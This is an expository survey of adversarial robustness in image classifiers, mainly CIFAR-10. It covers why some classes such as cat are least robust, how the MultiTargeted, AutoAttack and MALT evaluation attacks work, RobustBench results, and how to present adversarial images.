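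The weakest class is nearly always cat. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* tested four kinds of adversarial training against five attacks. In all 20 combinations, cat was the least robust class and automobile the most robust. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD for standard adversarial training and for hypersphere embedding, the variant with the highest overall figure:

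| Class | Standard adversarial training | Hypersphere embedding |
|---|---|---|
| automobile | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| truck | 66.8% | 73.2% |
| airplane | 63.8% | 64.9% |
| ship | 63.1% | 76.9% |
| horse | 59.5% | 70.5% |
| frog | 57.4% | 67.6% |
| bird | 39.1% | 41.0% |
| dog | 38.6% | 51.5% |
| deer | 36.7% | 47.9% |
| cat | 25.3% | 34.5% |
| all classes | 52.1% | 60.7% |

All four vehicles are above average, while bird, cat, deer and dog are below it.

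A weak attack can make the gap between classes look smaller than it is. When the same study rescaled the logits before computing the attack's loss, the hypersphere model's overall robust accuracy fell from 60.7% to 50.4%. Robust accuracy fell from 47.9% to 23.0% on deer and from 34.5% to 17.6% on cat, but by only 3.6 points on horse. The first attack had missed some adversarial perturbations of deer images, which made the class look more robust than it was.

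More recent work has found similar gaps. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.9% for ship and 21.2% for cat on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a common small network. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 that averaged 52.12% but reached only 24.2% and 30.9% on its two weakest classes. The paper lists these as classes 4 and 5, which are cat and deer if the numbering starts at 1, or deer and dog if it starts at 0. Training with sharper labels for the hard classes and softer ones for the easy classes raised the two figures to 30.2% and 39.1% with almost no change in the average, so the size of the gap depends partly on the training method.

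Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, compared classes without running any attack. For each image they computed

g(x) = √(π/2) · max(p_y − highest wrong probability, 0)

where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the true class, after a calibration step. The score is a lower bound on the L2 norm of any perturbation that changes the label. Averaged by class over 17 published robust CIFAR-10 models, it was lowest for cat in 76% of the models and highest for automobile in 10 of the 17. A poor search cannot distort this result, since there is no search. But the score depends directly on the network's confidence, and a low lower bound does not prove that a small successful perturbation exists.

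### Where the attacked images end up

*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* also lists the labels of all 1,000 cat test images before and after an untargeted attack on an adversarially trained network. The last column shows the results after the researchers replaced the background of each cat image with white and attacked it again.

| Network's label | Before the attack | After the attack | After the attack, white background |
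|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 710 | 262 | 403 |
| dog | 88 | 254 | 136 |
| frog | 64 | 139 | 116 |
| deer | 38 | 113 | 80 |
| bird | 43 | 82 | 72 |
| horse | 15 | 53 | 38 |
| airplane | 18 | 34 | 76 |
| truck | 14 | 33 | 50 |
| automobile | 4 | 16 | 22 |
| ship | 6 | 14 | 7 |

With the original backgrounds, the network mislabelled 738 cats after the attack. It classified 641 of them (87%) as other animals and only 16 as automobiles. This pattern matches the one-pixel results, even though the attack and the network were very different.

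These results are untargeted, so the small number for automobile does not prove that a targeted attack would fail to make a network classify a cat as an automobile. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* is a useful check because it includes targeted attacks towards all nine wrong classes. Its matrices divide into a block of animals and a block of vehicles, most clearly for an adversarially trained network. Attacks succeed more easily within a block than between blocks, and in the untargeted test the success rates between blocks are almost zero.

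*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* averaged the untargeted results of many published robust models. Like the one-pixel matrices, the resulting matrix was largely symmetric. It had only a few large values, mainly for the pairs cat and dog, automobile and truck, airplane and ship, deer and frog, and deer and bird.

### One perturbation for many images

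The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for every image. A targeted universal perturbation is a single pattern that pushes many different images towards the same target class. Hirano and Takemoto (2019), in *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, built one for each CIFAR-10 class. For ship, their method works like this:

1. Start with an empty perturbation.
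2. Add the current perturbation to a training image and check the label.
3. If the label is not ship, take one small targeted gradient step. If the image then becomes a ship, add the step to the perturbation, and shrink the perturbation if it exceeds the size limit.
4. Go through all 10,000 training images in this way, up to ten times, or stop once the network labels every image as a ship.

The perturbations were tested on two undefended networks using the 10,000 test images. With an L2 norm equal to 5% of the average image's norm, the success rate was above 80% for every target class. With a norm above 10% of the average, it was close to 100%.

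These rates include images that already belong to the target class. If all 1,000 ships keep their label, a rate of 80% means that 7,000 of the other 9,000 images (78%) are classified as ships. The perturbation is also large compared with those in attacks on single images. Its L2 norm is about 1.45 on the 0 to 1 colour scale, more than four times the average of 0.33 that Carlini and Wagner needed to reach a random target on their network.

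The 2025 attack in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* also uses one pattern per target, but computes it without any access to the attacked networks. It relies on CLIP, a public model that matches images with text. With a budget of 32/255, four times the usual one, the average success rates over seven families of networks were:

| Target class | Average success rate | Lowest family | Highest family |
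|---|---|---|---|
| truck | 98.45% | 95.96% | 99.83% |
| cat | 96.33% | 92.92% | 98.52% |
| automobile | 95.63% | 92.59% | 98.88% |
| horse | 90.56% | 80.85% | 96.09% |
| dog | 90.05% | 80.70% | 98.16% |

Either dog or horse was the hardest of the five targets for all seven families, and truck was the easiest for five of them. This agreement may partly reflect the specific patterns used, because all the networks were tested on the same dog pattern and the same truck pattern. A second dog pattern, computed from a different random start, might have worked better.

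### Do similar classes explain the easy pairs?

Some pairs may be easy to attack because their classes look alike, as cats and dogs do, or automobiles and trucks. Zhi and colleagues support this explanation with a two-dimensional map of the features that an ordinarily trained network computes for the test images. On the map, cat lies near dog, bird and deer, and far from automobile and truck. Under attack, an adversarially trained network mostly confused cat, dog, bird, deer and frog with one another. This evidence is suggestive, but they warn that such maps can distort the distances between classes.

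Removing a class is a more direct test. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* took 200 cat images that an attack had caused a network to classify as dogs, retrained the network without the dog class, and attacked the same images again. This time, 119 of the 200 resisted the attack rather than moving to another wrong class, so their main weakness had been the boundary with dog. The attack still succeeded on the other 81, which were therefore vulnerable to being misclassified as other classes too.

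A related experiment weakened the robustness term in the training loss for dog images only. Robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.6% for cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% for dogs. Robustness for the two classes depends on the same part of the image space, so some of a network's robustness on one class can come from reduced robustness on the other.

But the classes a network confuses don't always look alike to a person. The same study added coloured backgrounds to MNIST's handwritten digits, giving some digits the same background. After adversarial training, the network under attack confused digits that shared a background rather than digits with similar shapes. On CIFAR-10, airplane and ship images often share a blue background, and deer and frog images a green or brown one, which may be why these pairs are easy to confuse. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance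 Adversarial Attacks* also suggests this.

In the white-background test on cats, the number of cats that became dogs fell from 254 to 136. The network's use of backgrounds may explain this drop, but so may the limits on pixel values. A white pixel already has the maximum colour values, so an attacker can only darken it. Whitening the background therefore removes half of the attacker's range there, which would make the images harder to attack even if the network ignored backgrounds. The rise in cats labelled as airplanes, from 34 to 76, is harder to explain this way and suggests that the background affects which wrong class the network predicts.

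### Are some classes simply closer to a boundary?

An ideal attack with a fixed perturbation budget succeeds exactly when a suitable decision boundary lies within that budget of the image. In that sense, distance to the boundary explains every result, but it doesn't explain why cat images lie so close to one.

In *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022) estimated each class's distance from the decision boundary by counting how many very small attack steps it took to change the label. Classes that needed fewer steps also had lower robust accuracy. This is weak evidence that shorter distances cause lower robust accuracy, because both measurements come from nearly the same attack. An image that fails after a few steps will also count as a failure at the end.

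*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* reports attacks on 17 robust models, each attacked separately. All 17 classified the same 3,319 test images correctly under attack, and all 17 failed on another 2,471. If each model had a robust accuracy of 55% and their failures were unrelated, they would all succeed or all fail on fewer than one image in 10,000. The images that every model classified correctly were often airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships and trucks, while those that every model misclassified were often birds, cats, deer and dogs. Vulnerability must therefore depend heavily on the images, although the models also shared a training set and often used similar training methods.

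In the one-pixel study, changing pixels at random, with no search, altered the label of 49.70% of the Kaggle images on AllConv and 41.72% on Network in Network. This suggests that many of these images lie very close to a decision boundary. On VGG16, random changes worked for only 15.57%, so the distance also depends on the network.

Xu and colleagues offer a theory of why adversarial training widens the gap between classes. They consider two classes whose images follow bell-shaped distributions, one more spread out and therefore harder to classify. For the linear classifier they study, adversarial training has the same effect as moving each class's centre towards the other by the attacker's budget and then training normally. This shifts the boundary towards the harder class.

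A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the effect. The easy class has its centre at −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class has its centre at +2 and a standard deviation of 2. The attacker can move any point by 1. Ordinary training puts the boundary at −0.34, and adversarial training puts it at 0.24.

| Error rate | Easy class | Hard class |
|---|---|---|
| no attack, ordinary training | 4.8% | 12.1% |
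| no attack, adversarial training | 1.3% | 18.9% |
| under attack, ordinary training | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| under attack, adversarial training | 10.8% | 35.2% |

Adversarial training lowers the average error under attack from 25.3% to 23.0%, but only by helping the easy class at the hard one's expense.

The theory only partly fits CIFAR-10. It predicts the wider gap, and the error for cats on unaltered images rose steeply, from 11.3% to 34.8%. But the error for automobiles also rose, from 1.8% to 6.1%, while the theory predicts that it should fall. Cats also gained some robustness from adversarial training, though less than other classes did. The theory's model has only two classes and a straight boundary, and it leaves out whatever causes these differences.

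### Do some targets have features that are easy to add?

A universal perturbation that targets ship works on cats, trucks and frogs, so it must contain something that the network treats as evidence for ship in almost any image. It cannot rely on a close resemblance between ship and the source class. Hirano and Takemoto thought their patterns resembled the shapes of the target objects. If such features are easier to add for some classes than for others, those classes will be easier targets whatever the source.

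In the matrices for image-specific attacks, how easy a target class is to reach depends on the source class. Dog is an easy target for cats but a hard one for vehicles, and truck is an easy target for automobiles but not for animals. If target features alone explained the results, each target would be equally easy to reach from every source. Target features alone also don't easily explain the near-symmetry of the matrices, which links how easy a class is to reach with how easy it is to leave.

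Sun and colleagues also found that, in adversarially trained networks, the least robust classes were the ones attacked images were most often assigned to. This would be expected if cat lies close to several other classes, because images on both sides of a shared boundary would then be close to it. If cat features were just especially easy to add, that would explain why attacked images are often classified as cat, but not why cat images are themselves easy to attack.

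Target features may matter more as perturbations grow. Small, image-specific perturbations often cause cats to be misclassified as dogs, yet dog was on average the hardest of the five targets for the CLIP-based patterns, which had four times the usual budget. A test would apply both kinds of attack to the same network and images at several budgets and compare the full matrices. If the explanation is right, the animal and vehicle blocks should fade as the budget grows, and differences between target columns should replace them.

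## Why do tests of untargeted robustness run targeted attacks?

A test of untargeted robustness counts any wrong label as a successful attack. AutoAttack, the standard test for CIFAR-10, still targets one particular wrong class in 18 of its 20 attack runs per image, because gradient ascent misses fewer successful perturbations when it works towards one wrong class at a time. An untargeted perturbation exists within the budget exactly when a targeted one exists for at least one of the nine wrong classes, so nine targeted searches can test untargeted robustness.

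### MultiTargeted: one run per wrong class

Gowal and colleagues built an attack called MultiTargeted on this principle. It is ordinary PGD, except that the loss changes at every restart. In the run for wrong class t, the attack raises

L_t = z_t − z_y

which is the logit of class t minus the logit of the true class. For the cat image, the procedure is:

1. Pick a wrong class, such as dog, and a random starting point within the budget.
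2. Take PGD steps that raise the dog logit relative to the cat logit.
3. If the network outputs any label other than cat, count the image as broken and stop.
4. Otherwise, start again with the next wrong class.

MultiTargeted's loss compares the target class only with the true class, not with the other eight. If the run targeting ship ends with the image misclassified as dog, MultiTargeted has succeeded, although a targeted attack would have failed. Gowal and colleagues therefore classify it as an untargeted attack with an unusual surrogate loss.

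MultiTargeted does not need more computation than PGD. An experimenter with enough compute for 180 restarts can use all of them to maximize the margin loss or use 20 to target each of the nine wrong classes.

### A one-dimensional example

Gowal and colleagues explain the advantage with a linear classifier that has three classes and a single input value. Here is a version with invented numbers. The true class is cat, the attacker may shift the input by any δ between −1 and 1, and the logit differences are:

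- dog minus cat: −1 + 0.8δ
- ship minus cat: −1 − 1.5δ

With no shift, both differences are −1 and the label is cat. Shifting right raises the dog difference, but only to −0.2 at δ = 1, so no allowed shift produces dog. Shifting left raises the ship difference to 0.5 at δ = −1, which changes the label to ship.

The margin loss is the larger of the two differences, so its graph is a V with its lowest point at δ = 0. PGD climbs whichever arm it starts on. The right arm ends at δ = 1, where the label is still cat, while the left arm leads to a point where the label is ship. Each random start therefore has a 50% chance of success, and the probability that at least one of two starts succeeds is 1 − 0.5² = 75%.

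MultiTargeted uses one start to target dog and one to target ship. The ship difference rises steadily to the left, so the ship run succeeds wherever it begins.

In a more extreme example from the same paper, PGD with two restarts succeeds only 25% of the time. Each start then has about a 13% chance of success, and PGD would need ten starts to get back to 75%.

Gowal and colleagues also drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When an attack was possible, PGD with two restarts found it 96.16% of the time. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was. This makes robust models harder to test, because a good classifier leaves few wrong classes within reach.

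### When nine runs are enough

The example generalises to a theorem. Suppose the logits are a linear function of the image, z = Wx + b, for every image the attacker is allowed to use. Suppose also that the set of allowed images is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its members. MultiTargeted then finds an optimal perturbation within C − 1 runs, where C is the number of classes, which is nine runs for CIFAR-10.

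The proof rests on swapping two maximisations:

max over δ of [ max over t of (z_t − z_y) ] = max over t of [ max over δ of (z_t − z_y) ]

The left side is the untargeted problem. It maximises the largest of nine linear functions, which is a convex function, so gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum that is not the global one. On the right side, each of the nine inner problems maximises a single linear function. Any local maximum of a linear function on a convex set is also a global maximum, so gradient ascent with enough steps reaches a global maximum from any starting point.

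L2 and L-infinity budgets give convex sets of allowed inputs, even with the limits on colour values. The linearity assumption is weaker, since real networks are not linear. Without linearity, a targeted attack towards ship can also get stuck at a local maximum, and the margin loss may do better. Gowal and colleagues used non-convex sets of allowed inputs to construct examples that favour each method.

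How well the theorem applies therefore depends on how close to linear a network is within the budget. In a linear network, each logit has the same gradient everywhere. Gowal and colleagues therefore measured linearity by collecting the gradients of every logit at 100 random points within the budget around each of ten test images. The gradients of three CIFAR-10 models pointed in only a few directions, so these models were nearly linear near the test images. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model was much less linear.

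### The 2019 results

The measured gains follow the same pattern. The table compares robust accuracy under the two attacks, using the same number of gradient computations for each. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that also trains the network to give similar outputs on an image and its attacked version.

| Model | Budget (L-infinity) | PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
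| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% |

On CIFAR-10, MultiTargeted fooled one model on 46 more test images than PGD did, and the other on 63 more. These gains are small, but Gowal and colleagues ran PGD with 180 restarts of 1,000 steps each and tuned it separately for each model, while they kept MultiTargeted's settings fixed.

Adding more restarts to PGD barely strengthened the attack on the CIFAR-10 models, whereas MultiTargeted with one run per wrong class beat PGD with hundreds of restarts. MultiTargeted clearly beat PGD on three of four models even when it targeted only the two wrong classes with the highest logits.

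On MNIST, MultiTargeted broke 22 fewer images than PGD. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of linearity, which makes many restarts more valuable than a choice of losses. On a smaller, more linear MNIST network, MultiTargeted did better than PGD.

The benefit comes from trying every wrong class, not from having a target. This may be why Tariolle and Yger saw no significant gain on adversarially trained networks from fixing one target early. If the attack can't reach that class, it fails, as PGD does in the example above.

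### AutoAttack's four parts

Croce and Hein included targeted runs in AutoAttack, which they designed to work without any tuning by the user. It has four parts, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them:

| Part | Targeted? | Work per image | Passes through the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | no | 1 run of 100 steps | 200 |
| Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss | yes | 9 runs of 100 steps | 1,800 |
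| FAB | yes | 9 runs of 100 steps | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | no | 1 run of 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

The last column uses the pass counts in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* for an image that is still classified correctly after every part. A pass is one computation of the logits or of a gradient.

The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack is a minimum-distance attack that, like DeepFool, treats the decision boundaries as flat near the current image. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit at every step, which is practical with ten classes but not with 1,000. The targeted version uses only the boundary between the true class and one target, so the computation per run does not grow with the number of classes. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it is useful against networks whose gradients are misleading.

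### The difference of logits ratio

The second part of AutoAttack uses a loss that Croce and Hein call the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. Write z_(1), z_(3) and z_(4) for the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. The untargeted form is

DLR = − (z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

The numerator is the gap that the attack has to close. Because of the minus sign, the loss rises as the gap shrinks, and it becomes positive only when the model misclassifies the image. The cat image had logits of 4.0 for cat, 3.2 for dog, −1.0 for ship and −2.0 for every other class, so its DLR is −0.8/5.0 = −0.16.

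The denominator removes the effect of scale. If the network multiplies all its logits by 200, the gap becomes 160 and the denominator 1,000, so the loss is still −0.16. Cross-entropy lost its gradient entirely in that case. Adding the same number to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged, because the numerator and denominator are both differences between logits. The denominator also pushes the attack towards images for which cat and dog are nearly tied and the third class is far behind.

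The targeted form replaces the highest wrong logit with the target's logit and changes the denominator:

targeted DLR = − (z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

Ship has the third-highest logit for the cat image, so without the new denominator the fraction would be 5.0/5.0. The loss would stay at exactly −1 as long as cat remained first and ship third, and the attack would have no gradient to follow. With the average of the third and fourth logits in the denominator, the loss starts at −5.0/5.5, or about −0.91, and rises to −0.80 if the ship logit rises to 0.

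As in MultiTargeted, the numerator compares the target only with the true class. Overtaking cat is enough, even if dog ends up on top.

### How much the targeted runs find

Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted versions of the same attacks on published defences. With the DLR loss, the targeted version gave lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On the 24 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, targeting reduced robust accuracy by a median of 2.75 points and a maximum of 12.48. With FAB, the median reduction was only 0.41 points, probably because the untargeted version already compares all nine boundaries at every step. On MNIST, the untargeted versions usually did better, consistent with Gowal and colleagues' findings.

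The comparison is slightly biased towards targeted attacks, because they had nine runs while the untargeted attacks had five restarts. But Gowal and colleagues had found a similar advantage for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with equal computation, so the extra runs probably don't explain most of the difference.

Results for four CIFAR-10 defences show why AutoAttack needs several parts. Besides the model of Mądry and colleagues, they include defences by Kim and Wang, Pang and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues, all from 2020. The budget is 8/255, or the almost identical 0.031 for Xiao. The figures are robust accuracies:

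| Defence | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB, targeted | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Kim and Wang | 91.51% | 56.64% | 35.93% | 35.41% | 61.30% | 34.22% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

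Kim and Wang reported a robust accuracy of 57.23%, and the cross-entropy attack gives nearly the same figure. Auto-PGD with the untargeted DLR loss lowers it to 48.41%, and targeting each wrong class in turn lowers it to 35.93%. In this case, targeting reduced the measured robustness more than changing the loss did.

The defence by Xiao and colleagues shows the risk of relying only on targeted gradient attacks. Targeted FAB broke no images, while Square Attack, which is untargeted and uses no gradients, did better than any other attack in the ensemble. Targeted Auto-PGD still came within 12 points of Square Attack, and this was its largest gap from the best attack on any of the 49 models with fixed outputs. The largest gaps for the other attacks were 89 points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB.

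On conventional robust models, targeted Auto-PGD alone succeeds on nearly every image that the full AutoAttack does. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that one CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 67.33% under targeted Auto-PGD and 67.31% under all of AutoAttack. For another network, the figures are 63.45% and 63.44%. AutoAttack's other three attacks added two images for the first network and one for the second.

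Networks with random components, whose output can vary for the same image, are an exception. Croce and Hein attacked them with untargeted losses rather than targeted ones, averaging 20 gradients at each step. Cross-entropy gave the best results of these losses, but they reported no targeted runs for comparison.

Switching between different losses during a single run can also keep an attack from getting stuck, without using targets. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) found that this beat the single-loss versions on all 25 robust models they tested. They suggest that switching makes the search explore more widely. They allowed only 100 steps and no restarts, whereas nine targeted runs of that length take 900 steps, so their results are most relevant to someone who lacks the compute for a run for every class.

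### Choosing nine targets out of many

AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. On CIFAR-10, those are all the wrong classes. On CIFAR-100 they are 9 of 99, and on ImageNet 9 of 999, so an image from those datasets can count as robust because the attack never targeted a class that would have worked.

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* proposes a better way to choose the nine target classes. MALT (Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting) ranks the wrong classes by DeepFool's estimate of distance, which is the logit gap divided by the norm of the gradient difference. MALT computes this ratio once, at the original image, while DeepFool recomputes it at every step.

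Suppose dog has a logit gap of 0.8 and a gradient difference with norm 0.5, while frog's values are 1.5 and 2.0. The estimated distances are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for dog and 1.5/2.0 = 0.75 for frog. Frog is less than half as far away, but a ranking by logits would put dog first because its logit is higher.

MALT computes the ratio for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and runs targeted Auto-PGD towards the nine nearest. In two ImageNet examples, it succeeded with classes that ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, which AutoAttack would not have targeted.

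MALT lowered robust accuracy only slightly more than AutoAttack did. The difference was 0 to 0.07 points on four CIFAR-100 models, or at most seven of 10,000 images, and 0.02 to 0.06 points on five ImageNet models. But MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, and it was about five times faster on ImageNet and three and a half times faster on CIFAR-100.

By the paper's count, MALT needs 1,900 passes for an image that resists attack, and AutoAttack needs 9,727. Almost all of the difference comes from leaving out FAB and Square Attack. The ranking does not reduce the number of passes, but it may allow MALT to omit AutoAttack's other attacks on these models. A defence like that of Xiao and colleagues, on which Square Attack found the most adversarial examples, would be a harder test for MALT.

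Like the theorem about MultiTargeted, MALT relies on networks being nearly linear close to an image. The MALT paper proves a version of this for two-layer networks whose training images lie in a low-dimensional subspace. It also measures how much the gradient changes between an image and the edge of the budget. For robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, the change was very small in random directions and larger in the direction of an attack. The ratio is a further approximation because it gives L2 distances, while the tests used L-infinity budgets. The exact L-infinity distance for a linear classifier would have the sum of the absolute gradient differences in the denominator.

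On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack already targets all nine incorrect classes, so ranking them can only change the order of the runs. This saves time when an early run succeeds. If no run succeeds, the image needs all nine in any order, and this is the case for most images on the most robust models. Ranking would be more useful to someone who has the compute for only two or three targets per image.

### Current results on RobustBench

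RobustBench describes its CIFAR-10 leaderboard as a test against an "untargeted attack", although two of the four attacks in AutoAttack are targeted. The description is correct because an attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label.

The model by Bartoldson and colleagues with 73.71% robust accuracy was still first in the table that Croce and colleagues distributed with the RobustBench software in May 2026. A smaller network by the same group was third with 71.59%. Both figures are far above the mean of 53.44% that Bunzel gives for the 98 models on the leaderboard.

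The model in second place shows how much a standard test can miss. It is Bartoldson and colleagues' best network with an added operation called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, higher than the original network, and Bunzel names it as the most robust model on that basis. But RobustBench ranks models by the best known robust accuracy, and by that measure MeanSparse did not improve the network. An attack adapted to the model lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, using Auto-PGD with a smooth approximation in place of MeanSparse when computing gradients.

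For this reason, Croce and colleagues accept outside evaluations that lower a model's score. Two leaderboard entries carry figures from AutoAttack combined with MultiTargeted, which broke one more test image for one entry and six more for the other. Croce and colleagues also restrict which defences may enter. A model must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time for the same image, and not run its own optimisation while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

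The standard attack has not changed. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the same four parts, with the same two targeted, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard tool. Some researchers adjust it for their defences. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) tested a classifier whose internal state can jump when the image changes slightly, which makes its gradients unreliable. Wang dropped FAB as less effective and added attacks computed on substitute models, including the ordinary classifier underneath the defence.

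### Why robust accuracy does not give a targeted success rate

With ideal attacks, robust accuracy sets a ceiling on the success rate for a chosen target. Below that ceiling, the rate could be anything.

Suppose two networks each classify 1,000 cat images correctly, and an attack makes each network misclassify 700 of them. The attacker can make the first network label all 700 as dogs but none as ships, and can make the second label all 700 as any of the nine wrong classes. Both networks have a robust accuracy of 30% on cats, but the success rate of attacks targeting the ship class is 0% on the first and 70% on the second.

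A weak untargeted attack can also give a misleading comparison between models. One adversarially trained ImageNet network, which had extra layers for removing noise from its features, was more robust than another without them when the attacker had to reach a random target. Ordinary PGD suggested a difference too, but when Gowal and colleagues ran MultiTargeted and counted any wrong label as a success, the two networks were about equally robust.

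The targeted runs inside AutoAttack can't supply the missing rates, because AutoAttack stops attacking an image once one of its component attacks has broken it. In a short demonstration by Croce and colleagues, the network classified 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy broke 19 of those. The next attack ran only on the other 27 and broke one. On the full test set, cross-entropy alone breaks about 49% of the images that the model of Mądry and colleagues classifies correctly, so nearly half of those images never undergo a targeted attack.

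The runs that do take place also use the wrong criterion for measuring targeted success. The targeted DLR loss rewards raising the score for ship above the score for cat, and AutoAttack counts a success even if the predicted label changes to dog. To measure the success rate for ship, an experimenter has to attack every eligible image with a loss that requires ship to score higher than all nine other classes, and continue the attack if the label changes to dog.

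## What does looking at the adversarial images reveal?

Carlini and Wagner write of their CIFAR-10 image grids for the L2 and L-infinity norms that "no attack is visually distinguishable from the baseline image". They make no such claim about the L0 grid. An L0 attack changes few pixels but can change each by any amount, so it can leave isolated dots of the wrong colour.

On MNIST, they found the L0 changes noticeable, and a few of the L2 and L-infinity changes were visible too. The worst case was a 7 that the network labelled as a 6. A grey smudge stands out more on the plain black background of an MNIST digit than in a photograph. The MNIST network also needed larger perturbations than the CIFAR-10 network.

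These judgements come from the researchers' own inspection, not from a test with other viewers.

### What a grid can and cannot show

A grid is a quick way to find:

- visible artefacts, such as coloured speckle in a plain sky
- gross failures, such as a copy identical to the original or a picture of a different object
- the location of large changes, for example on the cat, along its outline or in the background

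Some programming errors are obvious in the images. If an attack adds 10 to a colour value of 250 and the software doesn't clip the result, an 8-bit image file may store 260 as 4, leaving black spots in bright areas.

A grid cannot show:

- the success rate
- whether a smaller perturbation would have worked
- how robust the model is
- whether the chosen images are typical

A full grid of 90 successes is weaker evidence than 90 independent successes would be, because it uses only ten original images. Suppose the attack fails on at least one of the nine targets for 26% of images. A random sample of ten originals would still produce a full grid about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

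The images are also a poor guide to robustness. A perturbation may be visible because fooling the model required a large change, or because the attack was inefficient. An invisible perturbation shows that the model is vulnerable on that image, but it doesn't show how many other images are vulnerable.

### Choosing, enlarging and amplifying the pictures

Carlini and Wagner used the first image of each class, but that image may be unusual. It is more informative to sort the successful attacks by perturbation size and print the ones at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, along with a few failures, so that readers see the range as well as a typical case.

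A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, or about 8 millimetres on a screen with 100 pixels per inch. At that size, even a fairly strong perturbation may be hard to see. Enlarging the image makes the perturbation easier to inspect, but smooth enlargement blends neighbouring pixels and can hide pixel-level noise. Repeating each pixel as a solid square preserves that noise.

Many papers also print the perturbation on its own. Its values can be negative, so the software has to shift them before displaying them. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds 128 to the differences and clips the result to the valid range. At a budget of 8, this gives values between 120 and 136, which look like almost uniform grey. To make the pattern visible, a paper can multiply the perturbation by a gain g:

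shown value = 128 + g · δ, clipped to the range 0 to 255

With a gain of 16, a perturbation of at most 8 steps fills the whole range from black to white. The amplified perturbation can look like strong noise even though nobody would notice it in the attacked image.

Some plotting software chooses the gain separately for each picture, so the largest change always fills the range. A perturbation of 2 steps then looks as strong as one of 8. Difference images are comparable only if they all use the same gain. They show where a perturbation falls and its pattern, but not how visible it is.

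### Drawing digits on a blank image

Papernot and colleagues ran their saliency-map attack on an entirely black MNIST image, targeting each of the ten digits in turn. A person could clearly recognise the target digit in the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5. The researchers took this as evidence that their saliency maps identify the features that matter for each class.

Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their stronger attacks. For each label and each of the three norms, they looked for the smallest change that would make the network give a black image that label, and then did the same with a white image. None of the digits was recognisable. Two of the results needed no change, because the network already labelled the black image as a 1 and the white one as an 8.

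The most likely explanation is that the earlier attack changed more pixels than it had to, since it never turns a whitened pixel back to black. On ordinary MNIST digits with a random target, Carlini and Wagner measured an average of 45 to 56 changed pixels for two versions of that attack and 16 for their own. The extra white pixels may have made the digits recognisable. The comparison is imperfect because the two teams trained different networks.

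A recognisable 3 shows only that strokes in the shape of a 3 are enough to produce the label. The shapeless image that also gets the label 3 is more informative, because it proves that the network can assign the label to an image that looks nothing like the digit. An evaluator who saw only the earlier pictures could easily have concluded that a resemblance was necessary.

### Why attacks on robust models can resemble the target class

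Visible target features can also come from the model. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, give a simple mathematical model that helps to explain why. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two kinds of features:

- one strong feature, which equals y with probability p, such as 95%
- d weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1

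With d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.6% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.997% of the time. Ordinary training favours a classifier that uses this average because the average is far more accurate than the strong feature.

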